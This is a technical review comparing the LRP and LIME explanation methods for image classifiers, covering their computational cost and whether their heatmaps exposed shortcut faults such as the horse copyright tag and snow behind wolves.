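- **LRP on pictures of cracks:** *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023) reports around one second for an image of 256 by 256 pixels on an older GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti. Gradient × input took a quarter of a second.

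LRP can be much slower than a plain gradient. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) timed both on four security classifiers, none of which analysed images. LRP was about as fast as the gradient or faster on three of them, but took nearly 40 times as long on the fourth. Both were still generally orders of magnitude faster than the other methods tested.

### Ways to make LIME faster

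**Batching** speeds up LIME by running many masked images through the classifier at once. It uses more memory but doesn't change the explanation, and the speedup levels off once the GPU is fully busy. LRP can also process images in batches, so batching doesn't make LIME as fast as LRP on a whole test set. If both methods keep the GPU busy, the difference in running time should move closer to the difference in the number of passes.

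**Using fewer superpixels** saves time only if the user also reduces the number of masks, because each forward pass takes just as long. Using fewer masks is reasonable because the surrogate has fewer coefficients to estimate. With ten superpixels there are only 1,024 possible masks, so LIME could evaluate all of them in about the time a default run takes, which would remove the sampling noise. Fewer superpixels also produce a coarser map.

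**Early stopping** means running, say, 100 masks at a time until the ranking of the most important regions stops changing. S-LIME's statistical test works on the same principle. An image with one dominant region might need only a few hundred masks, but one whose top regions are nearly tied could reach the maximum number. The lower-ranked coefficients remain noisy, and frequent checks make it more likely that the program stops because two rankings agreed by chance.

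Using a smaller fixed number of masks also reduces computation. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, 400 masks scored nearly as well on average as 4,000, with about a tenth of the computation. Repeatable individual explanations can require far more masks. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to text, in this case pathology reports, and found that repeatable explanations took about 50,000 altered versions of each report. Increasing the number from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

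### Access and programming

LRP needs access to the network's weights and activations, and a rule for every type of layer. Ready-made software such as Captum lacks rules for some types. A skip connection only adds two sets of activations, so the basic formula can divide the relevance according to what each contributed. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* nevertheless treats LRP as unusable on networks with skip connections.

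Many LRP toolboxes replace the backward calculation in every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes a lighter approach that modifies only the non-linear layers and then runs gradient × input. This approach is similar to the shortcut for conservative propagation.

HiLRP also relies on gradient software. Nishankar and colleagues needed explicit rules for only three groups of layers: normalisation and activation functions, attention, and linear or convolutional layers. It is still easy to miss a layer. Their pretrained networks came from the timm library, which has its own versions of some normalisation layers. If a programmer changes only the standard versions, the relevance can vanish without warning.

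They also checked that their changes didn't alter the classifier's outputs. On CrossViT, a transformer with two branches, the class scores changed by less than a millionth. This check can't detect a wrong backward rule, so a programmer also needs to measure how much relevance reaches each layer. Some networks also need tuning. For EfficientViT, Nishankar and colleagues lowered γ in the convolutional layers from 0.25 to 0.05.

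*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, a version of LRP, as "model-agnostic". If it works on many architectures, it could save much of this programming, but any form of LRP still needs access to the inside of the network.

LIME only needs a function that takes images and returns scores. The 2016 definition also allows yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, although each answer then carries less information. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that occlusion, which hides one region at a time, can explain third-party services such as Google Cloud Vision. LIME works under the same conditions. It needs no new rules for a new architecture, but the user must still prepare the masked images the way the classifier expects.

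### One image, a test set or a paid service

For a single image, a few seconds of running time rarely matter. Even ten LIME runs would take only about 44 seconds at the speed Lindl and colleagues measured. Either method is practical if working LRP software already exists for the network. Otherwise, LIME will usually be quicker, because adapting LRP to the network takes far longer than running LIME.

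For a whole test set, running time matters more. The table scales up the measured times, assuming that the speed per image stays the same:

| Method and source of the timing | One image | 1,000 images | 1,000 images, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, Nishankar and colleagues | 0.057 seconds | 57 seconds | Not needed |
| LIME, Nishankar and colleagues | 1.49 seconds | 25 minutes | 4.1 hours |
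| LIME, Lindl and colleagues | 4.43 seconds | 74 minutes | 12.3 hours |

At these speeds, AttnLRP would take 48 minutes to produce one map for each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. LIME would take 21 hours at its faster speed and two and a half days at its slower one. If adapting LRP to a network takes a programmer eight hours, LIME could explain about 6,500 images in that time at its slower speed, or 650 if it ran ten times per image with different random seeds. Adapting LRP therefore saves time only for larger collections, or when researchers plan to explain the same network repeatedly.

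LRP can't be run on a paid service that keeps its model private. A user could run it on a similar public network, but the maps would explain that network, not the service's model. LIME can be used, but its cost depends on the number of queries. If the service charged one dollar per thousand images, one explanation with 1,000 masks would cost $1, 1,000 explanations would cost $1,000, and repeating each with ten seeds would cost $10,000. Batching wouldn't reduce a per-image bill, so to spend less the user would have to use fewer masks and accept noisier or coarser maps. Some services also return only their top few labels, so LIME has no exact score for a mask when the class being explained isn't among them.

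## Have the explanations exposed faulty classifiers?

A classifier can score well on test images by relying on an accidental clue that they share with the training images. LRP and LIME have both revealed such shortcuts. In many of the published cases, though, the researchers had planted the fault or already knew about it. It is much harder to show that a heatmap would lead someone to a fault they did not suspect.

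### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

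The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was wrong about two of them, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

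| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but we can't tell how much of it LIME caused, because there was no control group and the same students answered the same questions twice. Some may have spotted the snow just by looking again, and twelve had named it before they saw any explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose the ten photographs, which determined the explanations the students saw. The fault they had planted decided nearly all of the classifier's answers, whereas a real classifier may rely on a shortcut for only some images.

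In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with control groups. They trained a biased Inception network on similar photographs and recruited 242 people online, each of whom saw at most one kind of explanation. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied examples and then predicted the network's answers to new photographs shown without explanations.

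| Explanation | Correct predictions after the third round |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Over the three rounds, SmoothGrad, occlusion and Grad-CAM were significantly better than no explanation. Colin and colleagues tested neither LRP nor LIME. Occlusion hides regions of the image, as LIME does, so its success makes it more likely that LIME did help the students. The tested method closest to LRP was gradient × input, but it represents only LRP's basic rule.

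A map can easily expose a classifier's reliance on snow, because the location of the evidence is enough to reveal it. In another of their experiments, Colin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods they tried helped people predict its answers. They suggest that people also needed to know which features the network detected in the highlighted regions, such as the shape of an ear. A method's deletion score also didn't predict how much the method would help people.

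LIME also exposed a fault that Ribeiro and colleagues had not planted, although in a text classifier. The classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in the atheism class. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, but rose to 69.0% after retraining without many of these words. In another experiment, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning improved accuracy on the web pages by using LIME's explanations to choose words to delete.

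### A copyright tag that meant "horse"

The best-known classifier fault found using LRP was real. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, a type of bag-of-words model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

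In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the collection.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the fault by editing photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the convolutional network, which suggests that the edit had not damaged the evidence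 for the horse itself. The Fisher vector classifier also detected a much larger share of the test horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. Its average precision for boats was 70.9%, not far below the network's 77.2%, so the test scores gave little sign of the problem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

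### Clustering many heatmaps

People found the horse tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group. It works in four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values.
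3. Link each map to the few others most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links.

If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the first few eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is noticeably larger. The number of eigenvalues before this jump is an estimate of the number of groups.

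SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones. But Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so this only showed that SpRAy could find it again.

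The aeroplane result is stronger evidence, because SpRAy revealed a fault in the convolutional network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so their software padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

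SpRAy compares maps by position, so it is well suited to clues that always appear in the same place, such as a corner tag or a border, but would have more trouble with clues that move around. If a classifier used the same shortcut for every image of a class, the maps might also form only one group, with nothing to mark it as unusual.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps by the kind of region they highlight, such as rock or water. It tests this method on a network trained with photographs of climbers on rock walls and divers underwater. These backgrounds were generally less important to a less biased network. The paper also uses LRP in an experiment with planted watermarks. In both experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance.

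### Biases in tumour images

Hägele and colleagues used LRP to study three faults in networks that recognise tumours in stained tissue. They knew about all three beforehand and tested each by comparing networks trained on different data.

The first fault came from labelling each of 2,116 breast tissue images only by the cell in its centre. LRP showed that a network trained on these images concentrated on the centre, and the network sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. Hägele and colleagues then trained a second network on randomly positioned crops, so that the labelled cell was no longer always in the middle. Its relevance was spread more evenly, and the area under its ROC curve improved by 5%. The paper's ROC curves mainly measure how well the heatmaps pick out cancer cells marked by a pathologist, so diagnosis did not necessarily improve.

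The second fault was a 5 by 5 pixel square added to the top left corner of every cancer image. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square, and its heatmaps highlighted the square instead of the tissue. In some images, the square was hardly visible to a person.

For the third, they left dead tissue out of the training data for skin cancer. The network then mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer, while another network, trained on data that included dead tissue, classified it correctly. These experiments show that LRP can reveal a medical classifier's fault in a single image and that changing the training data can confirm the cause. The experiments don't show whether a pathologist would have noticed the fault without already knowing about it.

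### Looking for an unknown fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested LRP and LIME on a planted fault. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

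The researchers compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using the similarity measure SSIM. LIME scored 0.59, LRP with the ε rule 0.65 and an LRP composite 0.69, while random noise would score almost zero. Both methods therefore revealed the fault, at least to someone who knew what to look for. Neither was much use for finding wrong labels in the training data, because for every method tested, the maps of mislabelled training images closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct labels.

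In a study from the same paper, 54 people decided whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. They saw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, but not LRP or LIME. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median ratings were 2 to 3 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds and 3 to 4 for a normal one. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant classifier highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they did not firmly reject it. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

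Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a larger study, with 200 participants, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They told only some of the participants what kind of fault to look for. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's answers. This study did not include LRP or LIME either.

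Among participants who had no warning, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without explanations. Both groups gave a normal classifier a median of 4. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier. A warning didn't change the SmoothGrad group's median. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, had a warning and used TCAV, which tests whether a classifier responds to a concept chosen by the user.

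The 2022 study also used automatic checks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The planted clues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The next table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. The faulty classifiers relied on the tag, unlike the normal ones.

| Method | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal |
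|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

On the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the classifier ignored it as when it relied on it. Someone who saw only the heatmap could easily have concluded that a normal classifier was faulty. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the classifier's weights are randomised, marked the tag most strongly for both dog classifiers. All the methods struggled to reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

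If the images don't contain the tag, a user has even less evidence of the fault. For hand X-rays without it, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps of the faulty and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But separately trained classifiers may produce different maps anyway, and an ordinary user has no normal classifier for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may help to detect unknown faults.

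These studies provide only indirect evidence about people using LRP or LIME to look for an unknown fault. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested LRP in an online study with separate groups of participants. The maps helped participants learn some of the image features that affected the network, but helped them very little to predict its answers to new images.

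### Testing what a heatmap suggests

A highlighted tag is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on it, and editing images can test that suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test in 2022 to decide which of their classifiers counted as faulty. They took images that had no tag and that the classifier had not assigned to the suspected class, added the tag, and calculated

score = images that switch to the suspected class / all images tested

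If 180 out of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. This test separates the two kinds of classifier much better than the dog heatmaps did, but the user must already suspect the tag. Few people would think of adding a copyright tag to a picture of a car unless they had first seen a heatmap highlight the tag.

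A map can reveal such a clue only if the image contains it and the map is computed for the class the clue supports. A tag that appears only on horse photographs won't show up in maps of car photographs. With LIME, the segmentation must also separate the clue from its surroundings. Ordinary superpixels often failed to do this for the identification codes on scanned documents.

Edits can mislead too, because removing a tag may leave an unnatural patch that affects the classifier. One check is to make a similar edit elsewhere in the image. Another is to run the edited image through a second classifier, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse images. When a fault affects the whole image or comes from the labels, changing the training data may be a better test.

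Sometimes the image being explained doesn't contain the clue to a classifier's mistake. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that mistook a sheep for a cow after training on images with a planted red patch. The test photograph had no patch, so a Grad-CAM map of it could not reveal the cause, and LRP and LIME maps would have the same limitation. The paper instead found the training image that had most influenced the answer, a sheep with a red patch, and mapped which of its pixels mattered. Most of the influence came from the patch. Retraining the network without the patches would show whether they had caused the mistake.
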